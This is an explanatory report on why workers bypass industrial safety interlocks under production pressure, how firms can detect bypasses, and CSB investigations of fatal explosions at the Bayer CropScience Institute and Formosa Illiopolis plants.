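# Production pressure to bypass safety interlocks, and designs that resist it

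## What interlocks do and why people bypass them

A safety interlock is a device or control logic that prevents a hazardous action until a stated condition holds. For example, an interlock keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open, and most factory machines and chemical plants have interlocks too. Interlocks protect people by stopping equipment, but this also stops production, so workers with a job to finish have long found ways around them. Engineers, sociologists and accident investigators have studied why. Some AI systems now have similar checks that halt work until a person approves the next step.

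### Interlocks, alarms and rules

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. On a computer-controlled lathe, this happens behind a sliding door with a switch that detects whether it is shut. While the door is open, the control system will not run the machine normally, and if someone opens it during a cut, the system commands a stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for such devices, calls this arrangement an interlocking guard. Some guards also have a lock that keeps the door shut until the danger has passed, which matters when a heavy part takes time to stop spinning. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, says employers should normally use fixed guards and turn to interlocked ones where the work needs routine access, so interlocks tend to be where people most often have to reach in.

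The other example is a valve at the bottom of each reactor at a plant in Illiopolis, Illinois. The reactors turned vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, into PVC plastic under heat and pressure. Each batch left through the valve, and opening it too early could flood the building with flammable vapour. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), a transmitter measured the pressure in the reactor, and above 10 pounds per square inch the control system held the valve closed, even if an operator turned the switch to open.

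The same plant had a gas alarm that sounded horns and flashed red lights over the entrances when detectors picked up one part per million of vinyl chloride in the air. A written rule required people to put on a respirator or leave when that happened. Alarms and rules both depend on how people respond. An interlock works without anyone's cooperation, so a person who wants to get past it has to do something to the equipment.

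### Bypasses, faults and mistakes

A bypass is any act that keeps a safeguard from doing its job while work goes on. Machinery standards use the term "defeat" for bypasses the designer did not intend. ISO limits the term to what a designer could reasonably foresee people doing by hand or with objects that lie around, such as screws, needles, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire. Defeat also includes unscrewing the switch with a screwdriver the worker already has, or using a spare copy of the part that triggers the switch when the door shuts. In March 2010, British inspectors visiting a hydraulics firm saw a lathe with a spare key in its door interlock, which allowed it to run at full speed with the doors open. Four months earlier, the trade magazine HSM reported, an inspector had stopped work on that lathe and another because their interlocks had been defeated.

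A faulty interlock differs from a bypassed one, though it may be just as dangerous. At another British engineering firm, an inspector found that someone had deliberately defeated the interlocks on four machines, while the interlock on a fifth was simply broken. SHP's *Safety guards were "deliberately defeated", court hears* gives the motive for the four as "production reasons". Repair fixes the broken interlock, but repairing the other four does little if those reasons remain. A firm that knows an interlock is broken and keeps the machine running is also bypassing it.

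At the Illiopolis plant, an authorised bypass, an honest mistake and an unauthorised bypass were all part of one event. If a reaction ran out of control, the emergency procedure required operators to connect the reactor to an empty one through the bottom valve, but the interlock kept that valve shut at high pressure. Borden Chemical, the plant's earlier owner, fitted an air hose that could open the valve directly, and required a supervisor's permission to use it. A properly authorised bypass has prior approval, a time limit, a record and some other protection in place of the interlock. The rules at Illiopolis required approval, but the supervisor did not have to watch, and using the hose left no trace.

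On 23 April 2004, an operator who was cleaning one reactor apparently went to the wrong one by mistake, found that its bottom valve would not open, and, without asking anyone, connected the hose that bypassed the interlock. The explosion killed the operator and four other people, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had to reconstruct events from the wreckage and from survivors. It concluded that he probably thought the vessel held only cleaning water and that the valve had malfunctioned. He seems to have mistaken a correct block for a false trip, which is a stop triggered when there is no danger.

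### Production pressure

Production pressure covers the orders, targets, shortages, deadlines and habits that give the person who decides whether to stop work something to lose by stopping. Much of the writing on it comes from medicine. *Production Pressures*, from the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, defines it as "overt or covert pressures and incentives". *Production Pressure and Anesthesia Professionals*, from the anaesthesia safety foundation APSF, also includes metrics, as well as pressure that people barely notice. In the AHRQ PSNet case, an anaesthetist who stepped in for a colleague at the last minute took the wrong vial from the refrigerator. He had never made that error before, and put it down to being rushed.

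Pay can pressure a worker to bypass an interlock even when no manager orders it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machinist paid by the piece has to open a guard 40 times in an eight-hour shift, and that each stop and restart takes a minute. The interlock then takes up 40 of the shift's 480 minutes, which reduces the day's earnings by about a twelfth. Workers may also bypass an interlock to see the cut clearly, save effort, or do a task that the closed door makes impossible. Bypassing is not limited to production runs. HSE describes a man who was setting up a machine with defeated interlocks in January 2022 when its saw caught him and left him paralysed from the chest down.

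Formosa Plastics, which bought the Illiopolis plant in 2002, removed the group leaders who had supported the operators in each area and left one shift supervisor responsible for the whole site. Operators on the lower level, where the valves were, did not normally carry radios, so they had to climb the stairs to find out why a valve would not open. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought that this inconvenience and the shortage of supervisors may have made operators more likely to guess. Its caution is fair, since the operator involved could not explain his actions.

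People can also feel schedule pressure from what they see around them. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) quotes an engineer on the US space shuttle programme who had watched colleagues work through evenings and weekends: "No one has to tell you that schedule is important".

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave a general account of how such pressures act over time in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He starts by observing that people hardly ever follow work rules to the letter. He notes that when civil servants want to disrupt work without going on strike, they follow the rules exactly. Any real job leaves choices open about method and timing, and the writer of an instruction cannot foresee all the conditions in which someone will carry it out.

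Rasmussen pictures those choices as a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of functionally acceptable performance. Crossing the last boundary may lead to an accident. Inside the space, people vary their methods from day to day, and he compares these small experiments to the random jostling of gas molecules. But workers also discover which methods take less effort, and management steadily pushes for lower cost. Together, these pressures turn the random variation into what he calls a "systematic migration", away from the economic and workload boundaries and towards the limit of acceptable performance.

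A lathe operator might bypass the door switch for one awkward set-up, then for every set-up, and after some months leave the spare key in the lock. Each change is small and saves a little effort.

Rasmussen's explanation of why defences against production pressure often fail applies to interlocks. Hazardous plants have several layers of protection, so that no single failure causes a disaster. For the same reason, breaching one layer has "no immediate, visible effect". Whether one person can safely breach a layer then depends on which other layers other people have already breached, and nobody on the spot can see that. His example is the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where separate departments and organisations made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, harbour facilities and timetables that together created the conditions for the capsizing. He argues that such defences tend to decay when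 cost pressure dominates. Preventing the particular slip that sets off an accident would then probably just mean that something else sets it off.

He thinks safety campaigns counter the pressure only while someone keeps them up, and wider safety margins tempt people to use up the extra room. He puts more hope in making the limits of safe operation visible and letting people practise near them.

The model is more convincing about the direction of drift than about its extent or speed. Its diagram has no units, and it gives no rate of drift. Rasmussen supports it with his own field studies and with court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Court reports on disasters don't cover organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often drift ends in disaster.

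### Vaughan and the normalisation of deviance

Drift explains why work moves towards danger, but it doesn't fully explain why competent people keep deciding that all is well despite clear evidence of danger. Vaughan examined this problem in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

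A presidential commission found that O-rings had been suffering damage for years and that NASA had repeatedly waived a formal constraint on launching. Thirteen months into her research, Vaughan discovered that the actions she had taken for violations, including the waivers, complied with NASA's own rules. A waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review. She had chosen the case as an example of organisational misconduct, and it had looked like managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule.

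Vaughan found in the archive a sequence that repeated from flight to flight. Engineers inspected the boosters after a mission, found damage, and treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next shuttle came back safely, and the decision became a precedent for accepting the same damage again, and later for accepting more. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to regard departures from its earlier expectations as normal.

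She gives three causes and holds that none would have been enough alone. First, the engineers' own precedents created a shared belief that the joint was safe. Second, in a programme short of money, the wider engineering culture made compromise between cost, schedule and safety part of ordinary work. One manager told her that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster, while eroded seals had no serious economic cost. Third, the organisation itself reduced the information passed upward, which she calls structural secrecy. Thick packets of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

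People often apply the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to taped-down switches and propped-open guards, but these differ from the *Challenger* case. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan stated that nobody broke a rule in the booster decisions; NASA normalised technical damage. A worker who puts a spare key in an interlock usually does break a rule, and knows it. Vaughan suggests that the same process may also contribute to rule-breaking, and cites an older study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment. The executives knew they were acting illegally, but they were following the custom of their industry and did not think of themselves as deviant. Their case is closer to interlock bypassing than *Challenger* is, though Vaughan concedes that the research on how the process contributes to rule-breaking is not extensive.

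### Does explanation excuse?

Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, read Vaughan's manuscript and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint carries weight because he worked in the same culture, under the same schedule, and still said no. If people's surroundings determine what they do, it is hard to see why he deserves credit or why those who overruled him deserve blame.

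Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan's book mostly persuasive, but objects that its argument that there was no wrongdoing too often rests on showing that people followed the procedures. This, he writes, "tends to assume what needs to be proven", since people can also use procedures as cover. He adds that Vaughan had limited access to events inside Thiokol, where managers shut the engineers out of the final decision and where worry about the seals may have been greater than the documents suggest.

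Vaughan writes that "punishment is appropriate" for actions that cause social harm, but she objects to stopping there. If a company dismisses the person but leaves the targets, staffing and flow of information unchanged, the next person in the job faces the same choice. She also holds managers responsible when they cut staff without lowering output goals, because this raises the pressure on everyone who remains. In her view, regulators could make them match the goals to the resources. Meiksins agrees that a fixation on middle managers distracts from the elites who shaped their decisions. Rasmussen had warned that after an accident it is always easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice.

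This is a good answer about prevention, but it settles less about blame. A choice can be easy without being the only one available, and Boisjoly's conduct is evidence that there was an alternative. An investigator who finds a key in an interlock can hold the operator to account and still ask what the bypass saved and who set the target that made it worthwhile.

### What accident-free experience can show

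Richard Feynman, the physicist on the *Challenger* commission, accused NASA of playing "Russian roulette" by flying again because it had got away with it the last time. Vaughan rejects the charge because engineering analysis supported each decision, but she agrees that successful flights helped convince people to keep flying. A worker who bypasses an interlock generally has no analysis, only the record of previous bypasses. The figures below, all illustrative, show how little a worker can learn from that record.

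Suppose that each bypass carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* bypasses without one is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 200 bypasses:

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

If 1 bypass in 1,000 leads to an accident, a person who bypasses an interlock 200 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing one. A group of 200 such people would make 40,000 bypasses and should expect about 40 accidents. Roughly 164 of them would still have a clean record, and could say truthfully that in their experience the bypass has never hurt anyone.

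A clean record does little to distinguish a dangerous practice from a safe one. Suppose a worker initially thinks the risk of an accident per bypass is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The chance of 200 bypasses without an accident is 82% at the higher risk and 99.8% at the lower. After 200 bypasses that each saved time and caused no accident, the worker's confidence in the lower risk should have risen only from 50% to about 55%.

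If ten workers each bypass an interlock 200 times, the chance that none of them has an accident is only about 14%. By pooling their experience, a firm could therefore learn the risk in a year or two, while one operator might not learn it in a career. But the firm would have to know about the bypasses, and it can't count those made with a hose or a key that leaves no trace.

The calculation also depends on the risk per bypass staying the same, which Rasmussen's argument about layers of protection gives reason to doubt. If a colleague disables some other safeguard and the risk rises to 1 in 50 per bypass, the job will seem the same as it did the day before, but the next 20 bypasses will carry about a one in three chance of an accident.

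## How to find out whether interlocks are being bypassed

An often-quoted estimate is that people bypass 37% of the safeguards on machines in German metalworking, either temporarily or permanently. The figure is an average of opinions from people who knew the plants, not a count. Researchers in Britain, Switzerland and Quebec have also found bypassing to be common, without measuring how common. A single plant can get a better figure for itself by checking its own machines.

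### The German study

HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, began its study in September 2003 because accident statistics did not record whether someone had bypassed a safeguard. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes the study's two questionnaires. Inspecting every plant would have given the best answer, but the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms, and inspectors would have had to see the machines as people really used them.

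In 2004, 940 people answered the first questionnaire. About 65% were insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were managers and other employees attending training courses. They estimated what percentage of safeguards people had bypassed permanently and what percentage temporarily. The average estimates were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to the well-known figure of 37%.

Sources disagree about what the 37% refers to. An English press release on the website of DGUV, HVBG's successor, applies it to "all stationary industrial machines". The German questionnaire was about protective devices, so the press release is wrong, and KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) correctly applies the figure to devices. The difference matters because a machine can have several devices. Suppose ten machines have three guards each, and workers have bypassed 11 of the 30 guards, or about 37%.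 Those 11 could all be on four machines, or spread across all ten.

The estimates also varied widely. For temporary bypasses, the standard deviation was 20 percentage points, nearly as large as the average. Inspectors' estimates added up to about 38%, and those of company safety specialists to about 32%. The specialists see their plants every day but may not want to think badly of them, while inspectors see many plants but only briefly.

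Inspectors used the second questionnaire when they found a bypassed safeguard or an employee pointed one out. They recorded 202 cases. Every machine in this sample had a bypass, so the sample can't show how common bypassing is, but it helps show where to look. The table lists the five most frequently named safeguards and the five most frequently named tasks. An inspector could name several of each for one machine.

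| Machine (202 cases) | Safeguard (279 entries) | Task (514 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Machining centre: 51 | Electromechanical position switch: 117 | Set-up and adjustment: 101 |
| Computer-controlled lathe: 33 | Machine casing: 49 | Automatic production: 100 |
| Press: 27 | Guard lock: 31 | Programming and test runs: 55 |
| Computer-controlled milling machine: 15 | Cover: 24 | Readjustment: 47 |
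| Conventional milling machine: 11 | Fence: 16 | Clearing faults in the workflow: 32 |

The position switch on a guard door often has a separate metal tongue, the actuator, that enters the switch as the door closes. Of the 126 descriptions of how people had made the bypass, 40 involved unscrewing this tongue and leaving it in the switch, and only four involved software. Apfeld and colleagues concede that inspectors probably found visible bypasses more easily, so the true share of software changes could be higher.

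Many of the bypassed machines were fairly new. Of the 185 whose age the inspectors recorded, 58% dated from 1995 or later. At least 109 of the 202 machines (54%) carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a machine meets European safety requirements. Among the 151 whose markings the inspectors noted, the share was 72%, and only this figure fits the press release's "great majority". These results make it hard to blame bypassing on obsolete equipment, but they don't show that people bypass new machines more often than old ones, because the study did not establish how many of the plants' machines were new.

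The experts' impressions and the recorded cases differed most over automatic production. When asked in the first questionnaire for the three tasks that most often led to bypassing, 423 of 939 people chose clearing faults on the machine, and only 143 chose automatic production. Yet inspectors recorded a bypass for automatic production on about half the machines. Part of the reason may be that in 69% of cases, people did not undo a bypass made for a particular task before they returned to automatic production.

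### What other surveys add

DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, published in February 2024, seems to be the newest large survey, though its answers date from 2020 to 2022. The 839 respondents were mostly safety specialists and came from all industries. On average, they estimated that people bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. They named fault-finding most often as the task during which people bypassed safeguards.

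The 37% figure is a share of safeguards in metalworking and the 27% figure is a share of machines in all industries, so the difference between them does not show that bypassing fell. In the newer survey, the figure for wood and metalworking was 29.6% of machines. Most respondents (57%) believed that bypassing had declined over the previous ten years, but this is also an opinion.

In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, an information sheet from the institute that ran the survey, Otto (2022) considers the estimate valid because of the large number of replies. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for bias in who chose to answer. DGUV found its respondents through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media, and people who already worried about bypassing may have been more likely to take part. The average also depends on the mix of firms. Respondents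 from firms with fewer than 50 employees put the share of bypassed machines at 37.1%, compared with 23.1% for those from large firms, and more than half of all respondents came from large firms.

For the British research, HSE's laboratory interviewed managers, supervisors and operators about computer-controlled machine tools. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* reports that they regarded bypassing as the norm and associated it with setting up, trying out new programs, clearing away metal chips and smoothing sharp edges. Bypassing was common on "semi-CNC" machines, which have limited computer control. Jeremy Procter, who runs a guard manufacturer, adds in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* that supervisors and managers often knowingly ignored it. HSE warns that the study was small and may not apply to all British engineering.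 It is better evidence of how people in those workshops saw bypassing than of how many machines had bypassed interlocks.

After a prosecution, an HSE inspector called disabling interlocks "a common failure in engineering companies", according to Irwin Mitchell's *Engineering firms warned about interlocking guards*. The inspector had presumably seen many workshops, but those that come to an inspector's attention are unlikely to be typical.

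The Swiss accident insurer Suva surveyed 300 companies and found bypassed protective devices in half of them, according to *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), a study from Quebec. The share of companies with a bypass is a poor guide to the share of safeguards bypassed. If people bypassed just 1% of safeguards, independently of one another, a company with 69 safeguards would still have a 50% chance of having at least one bypassed (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50).

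The Quebec study reports bypassing in 20 of 37 activities, or 54%. Five safety practitioners in four plants examined 18 machines, using a tool that estimates the likelihood of bypassing from a list of possible incentives. Bypassing was most common on lathes, conveyors and presses, and happened mainly during adjustment, processing and fault-finding. But the researchers had chosen companies familiar with the problem, and the practitioners mostly chose activities that were central to a machine or in which they thought bypassing was possible. They reported that workers could not bypass the safeguards in any of the activities they left out. If they had left out 163 activities, for instance, the share across all 200 would have been 10%. This selection was reasonable for testing whether the tool worked, which was the researchers' aim, and they say that four plants are too few to generalise from.

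### Watching the work and checking the switches

To measure its own bypass rate, a plant should list its interlocks and check each one, or a random sample if there are too many. Checking only the machines people already suspect would repeat the problem with the Quebec figure.

The surveys suggest checking during set-up, cleaning and fault-finding, which a tour during steady production misses. The person checking should therefore watch a whole job, from the tool change and the first trial part to the final clean-up, and should include night shifts. They should mainly watch for dangerous movement with the guard open. Some machines have a special mode that allows limited movement with the guard open under other protection, such as reduced speed, so the observer has to know what the machine is supposed to allow.

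With the machine stopped and the door open, the observer should look into the switch. The actuator should have moved away with the door, and if there is a tongue in the switch, someone has put it there. Other signs include:

- a spare actuator in a drawer or toolbox, or on a key ring;
- tape, a magnet or a piece of metal on a sensor;
- missing or worn screws around a switch;
- a jumper wire in the control cabinet, which joins two terminals so that the controller receives a "door closed" signal whatever the door does.

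Only a qualified person should open the cabinet, with the power isolated. Changes to software require a comparison with the approved version.

Simple checks can find many bypasses. In one British case, workers had disabled the switch on a machine tool for at least two years before an employee was injured. The HSE inspector said in *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* that a visual check would have revealed this immediately. Other bypasses are harder to see. SOE's *Safety first* describes a mixing machine on which a metal cover kept a proximity switch from closing a flap. Work continued as normal until a supervisor looked through the flap and knocked the cover off, and the flap closed on him.

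Visual inspection can miss a hidden bypass, so a qualified person should also open each guard under controlled conditions and confirm that the machine stops and will not restart. This test also finds interlocks that are broken rather than bypassed. SHP's *How interlocked guards often fail* advises repeating such checks at a suitable frequency and warns that two faults can mask each other. The tester should therefore try each guard separately.

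Purchasing records can also point to bypassing. Manufacturers of position switches admitted privately to Apfeld and colleagues that they sold far more actuators than switches. Some of the extra actuators must replace damaged ones, but a plant that has bought 30 actuators for ten switches should be able to account for the extras.

All these physical checks are limited because they show the state of the machine at only one moment. In the German cases, making a bypass took 12 minutes on average, and 90% of the bypasses were quick to undo. People who know that an inspection is coming can easily remove a bypass and put it back afterwards.

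### Comparing output and door openings

Production records also cover the hours when nobody is watching. Suppose a machine needs four minutes to cut a part, and stopping, changing the part and restarting takes another minute with a working interlock. An eight-hour shift then has time for at most 480 ÷ 5 = 96 parts. If the record shows 108, or one about every 4 minutes 27 seconds, someone may have bypassed the interlock, but a faster cutting program or a dozen parts left over from the previous shift could also explain the number.

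The one-minute figure has to come from a trial in which someone confirmed that the interlock was working. If the planning department timed the job on a bypassed machine, the official cycle time already reflects the bypass, so the comparison won't reveal it. Output below 96 doesn't rule out a bypass either, because the time saved may have gone into breaks or repairs.

Door records can give more direct evidence of bypassing. Many control systems can log each time a door switch opens. Suppose a machine made 60 parts in a shift and the operator had to open the door to remove each one, but the log shows only 5 openings. At least 55 of the required openings are missing. The most likely explanation is that, for most of the shift, the switch was signaling that the door was closed even when the operator had it open.

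If the log shows only 5 guard openings for 60 parts, investigators should rule out innocent explanations before concluding that the interlock was bypassed. A fixture that holds 12 parts would need exactly five openings, so they should check at the machine whether each part needs its own. The operator may also have used another hatch, the switch may be faulty, or the log may miss short openings. If all five openings fall in the first half-hour, the operator may have fitted a bypass after the fifth part. If they come at regular intervals, batches are more likely. Investigators can also compare shifts that make the same part on the same machine, since the fixture could hardly explain 60 openings by day and 5 by night.

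A log with 60 openings is weaker evidence that nobody is bypassing the interlock. The work may have required more than 60, because operators also open doors to measure parts and clear chips. And if the log takes its signal directly from the switch, a jumper wire further along the circuit can defeat the interlock while the log still looks normal.

Fault records can also be unreliable. Apfeld and colleagues point out that a bypass can make faults so easy to clear that nobody reports them, and the buyer never complains to the manufacturer. They recommend counting how often operators clear faults, to check the machine against its specification and not to incriminate staff. If a machine often jams but staff rarely request repairs, that would be a reason to go and watch it in use.

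### Asking without blame

When records show something odd, operators usually know what it is. The German study offers some evidence that inspectors learn different things when they involve employees. The firm's employees helped fill in about half of the 202 questionnaires. Those questionnaires more often listed set-up, readjustment, fault-clearing and cleaning as reasons for the bypass, and they included 20 bypassed guard locks, compared with 11 in the others. Firms that let employees take part may have been more open to begin with, so employee involvement may not account for the whole difference.

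Workers have several reasons to keep quiet about bypassing. They may fear discipline or prosecution, and 58% of the operators were unclear about the legal and company consequences. About 14% said that others expected them to bypass, so an honest answer could get a supervisor into trouble. About 30% sometimes concealed a fault and fixed it themselves. An operator may also expect the inspector to take away the spare key without making the job any less awkward.

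Some operators see nothing worth reporting. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger from the bypass at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. About 5% of operators did not know that their machine had a bypass. Many people who work with a bypassed machine will therefore sincerely answer yes to a question such as "Is your machine safe?"

One question in the German questionnaire was whether operators gladly accepted the higher accident risk and were brave. About 29% said yes, but the result is hard to interpret because the wording combines two questions and makes one answer flattering. The questionnaire also had better, open questions about what practical benefit the bypass had and what would have to change on the machine so that nobody wanted one. An inspector who has not yet found a bypass can ask which jobs the door makes difficult, or ask the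 operator to demonstrate how to clear a typical jam, with the power off.

The person asking should first explain what will happen to the answers. In an interview for the German report, Audi's representative said that the company imposed no sanctions and looked for the causes. Meissner, a foundry toolmaker also interviewed, confiscated the bypass device, usually a home-made door contact, and warned of consequences under employment law for a repeat. Audi's policy gives workers less reason to hide a bypass, though neither firm gave figures on which approach uncovers more bypasses. *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020), the thesis behind the Quebec study, similarly recommends periodic audits that examine incentives "rather than blaming operators".

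An inspector can ask about a bypass without blaming anyone and still have it removed. DGUV's respondents estimated that 33% of machines were bypassed in firms where a supervisor had known of at least one bypass, compared with 22.9% in firms where no supervisor had. Tolerance may encourage bypassing, but the difference could also arise because supervisors are more likely to come across a bypass in firms that have more of them. Either way, an inspector can't promise that nothing will happen after a bypass is reported. The inspector can more honestly promise that nobody will be punished for reporting it, that the machine will stop until it has proper protection, and that someone will come back to the operator with a way to do the job.

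## Plant accidents that followed a bypassed interlock

Surveys and inspections can reveal that someone bypassed an interlock, but seldom what that person believed at the time. Accident investigators often have to find that out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) examined three explosions at American plants in 2004 and 2008 in which workers had bypassed a safeguard. Similar accidents have killed workers at plants that sterilise goods with radiation. Production pressure is a plausible motive in all of these cases, but the evidence for it varies a good deal, and a mix-up explains one of them better.

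### Bayer CropScience, 2008

Bayer CropScience made the insecticide methomyl at Institute, West Virginia. The process left waste solvent with methomyl dissolved in it. The plant burned this waste as boiler fuel, but first it had to destroy most of the methomyl, which it did in a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel called the residue treater. When methomyl gets hot enough, it breaks down and releases heat and gas.

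According to CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), operators had to fill about 30% of the vessel with clean solvent, circulate it with a pump and heat it to 135°C before letting in any waste. At that temperature, the methomyl in the waste breaks down almost as fast as it enters, so little accumulates, and the solvent absorbs the heat. In a cool vessel, the methomyl accumulates. If the mixture then warms up, a large amount can break down at once, and the reaction gets faster as the temperature rises. Separate interlocks held the feed valve shut if the vessel was too cool, if its pressure was too high or if the solvent was not circulating.

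The heater was too weak to satisfy the temperature interlock. The original design specified a minimum of 85°C, which left too much methomyl in the waste. Later studies found that the right temperature was 135°C, and engineers added a heater to reach it. More than one operator told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some operators therefore bypassed the interlock, opened the feed valve by hand when the solvent was five or ten degrees short, and let the reaction supply the remaining heat.

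This worked as long as the vessel already held plenty of hot solvent, and over time it became normal practice. But the bypass removed the 135°C limit rather than lowering it to 130°C, so the valve would open at any vessel temperature.

In August 2008 staff restarted the unit after a long shutdown, during which Bayer had replaced both the residue treater and the control system. Much of the equipment was not ready. One valve was missing, another was broken, and only one of the two centrifuges worked. The faulty valves upset the balance of solvents, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. Operators opened the centrifuge, found no crystals and concluded that the unit had not made any methomyl. Laboratory results showed that it had, but the staff did not review them. The waste contained as much as 40% methomyl, compared with about 22% normally.

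At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve to the residue treater, which was nearly empty and unheated. About 1,300 gallons flowed in over the next 14 hours. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed had started. Shortly after 6 p.m., with the liquid at 60 to 65°C, operators started the circulation pump and put the heating on automatic. The heater's steam valve was closed, but the chemicals had already begun to break down and were heating themselves. The temperature climbed much as it did in any start-up, so the control-room operator thought the heater was working.

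A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The control-room operator suspected a blocked vent, a common problem, and sent two colleagues to look. Minutes later the vessel exploded, killing one of them at the scene. The other died of burns 41 days later. Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. Debris struck the steel blanket around a nearby tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984, but did not damage the tank.

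A working temperature interlock would have kept the waste out of the cold vessel. The operators would probably also have found the closed steam valve, because they would have been waiting for the vessel to heat up and it would not have.

A contractor had bypassed the circulation interlock while installing the new control system, and nobody restored it before the restart. Separate decisions by separate groups had therefore removed two of the three protections on the valve, which is the situation Rasmussen warned about. Operators also overrode a trip that stopped the centrifuge when its liquid level was too high. They blamed the new control system, and a faulty relay was indeed causing trouble, but the high level was real. It came from the same uncrystallised methomyl that was on its way to the residue treater.

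#### Who knew, and who could do it

According to the CSB report, bypassing a safety interlock required a password that control-room operators did not have. But supervisors at the site commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass safeguards that were troublesome during start-up. In August 2008, a supervisor's login was active on the screen for editing interlocks, and anyone in the control room could use it. This explains why the report attributes the explosion to a "lack of password access control" even though a password existed.

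The open logins complicate another finding, that management did not know about the bypasses. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer had eliminated the unit's first-line supervisor positions and given their work to self-directed teams. The CSB judged that managers were by then too far from the process to know what operators did. But the people who left their logins open must have known what the logins were for. Word of the practice seems not to have reached senior management.

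In 2005, Bayer's hazard analysis team considered a runaway reaction that could burst the residue treater. It decided that the vessel needed no further protection because the temperature interlock would "function as intended". The team covered 37 parts of the process in 12 days of about six hours each, or roughly two hours per part, and most of the operators on the team attended for only a few hours. It noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system, but made no recommendation about this. The team apparently did not know that the heater was weak, so it did not ask anyone to fix it, and operators still had a reason to bypass the interlock.

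An earlier explosion, in 1993 under a previous owner, killed one worker elsewhere in the same unit. Investigators traced it to a faulty flow indicator, not a bypass, but they still recommended revising the interlock bypass procedure to cover temporary bypasses "such as during a unit startup".

#### The pressure to restart

Management had set no deadline for the restart, but the site needed methomyl to make another insecticide, Larvin, and its stocks were dwindling while world demand for Larvin had grown. The staff knew how much this mattered to the business. They were also running out of fresh solvent because the start-up problems had used it faster than expected. To get more, they had to start the solvent recovery system, whose last stage was the residue treater. The CSB lists the solvent shortage as a pressure on the operators. Many of them had been working 60 to 70 hours a week, though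 investigators could not determine whether fatigue affected any decision.

These facts explain the hurry to restart better than they explain the bypass. Some operators had bypassed the temperature interlock at earlier start-ups because of the heater, regardless of stock levels. The August 2008 start-up differed in that the vessel was empty and cold when feeding began, and the staff could not explain who had decided to do this. Production pressure is a likely reason for the skipped steps, and because bypassing the interlock was habitual, nothing prevented people from skipping them.

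Bayer did not rebuild the unit. It spent more than $25 million on changes, including a large cut in the amount of methyl isocyanate on site, and announced in January 2011 that it would stop using the chemical. The CSB asked the company to check the assumptions behind its hazard analyses and to examine the risk of someone intentionally bypassing a safeguard in each scenario.

### Formosa Plastics, 2004

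At the Illiopolis plant described earlier, an operator used an emergency air hose to force open the bottom valve of a working reactor, and five people died. The hose was there partly because of environmental rules. Without it, a runaway reaction could open the relief valve and release vinyl chloride into the air, which the company would have to report. But anyone who wanted to open the bottom valve for another reason could also reach the hose.

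There is good physical evidence for a mix-up. The operator had been cleaning reactor D306, but the reactor that emptied was D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four. In the wreckage, investigators found D306 with its top open, a pressure washer inside and its drain valve closed. Opening that valve would have been the next cleaning step. At D310, they found the bottom and drain valves open and the emergency hose connected, which is what one would expect if someone had meant to drain D306 but gone to the wrong reactor. Both reactors were clearly labelled, but nothing on the lower level showed whether a reactor was in use. D310 was at roughly 70 pounds per square inch, seven times the interlock's limit.

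Operators had made this mistake before, at Formosa and elsewhere. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists cases in which workers emptied the wrong PVC reactor, killing four people at a plant in Japan in 1961 and one person in New Jersey in 1966. In June 2003 an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge opened the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which happened not to ignite. Managers at Illiopolis heard about this but took no action because their reactors had an interlock on the bottom valves and Baton Rouge's did not, even though any operator with a hose could bypass it.

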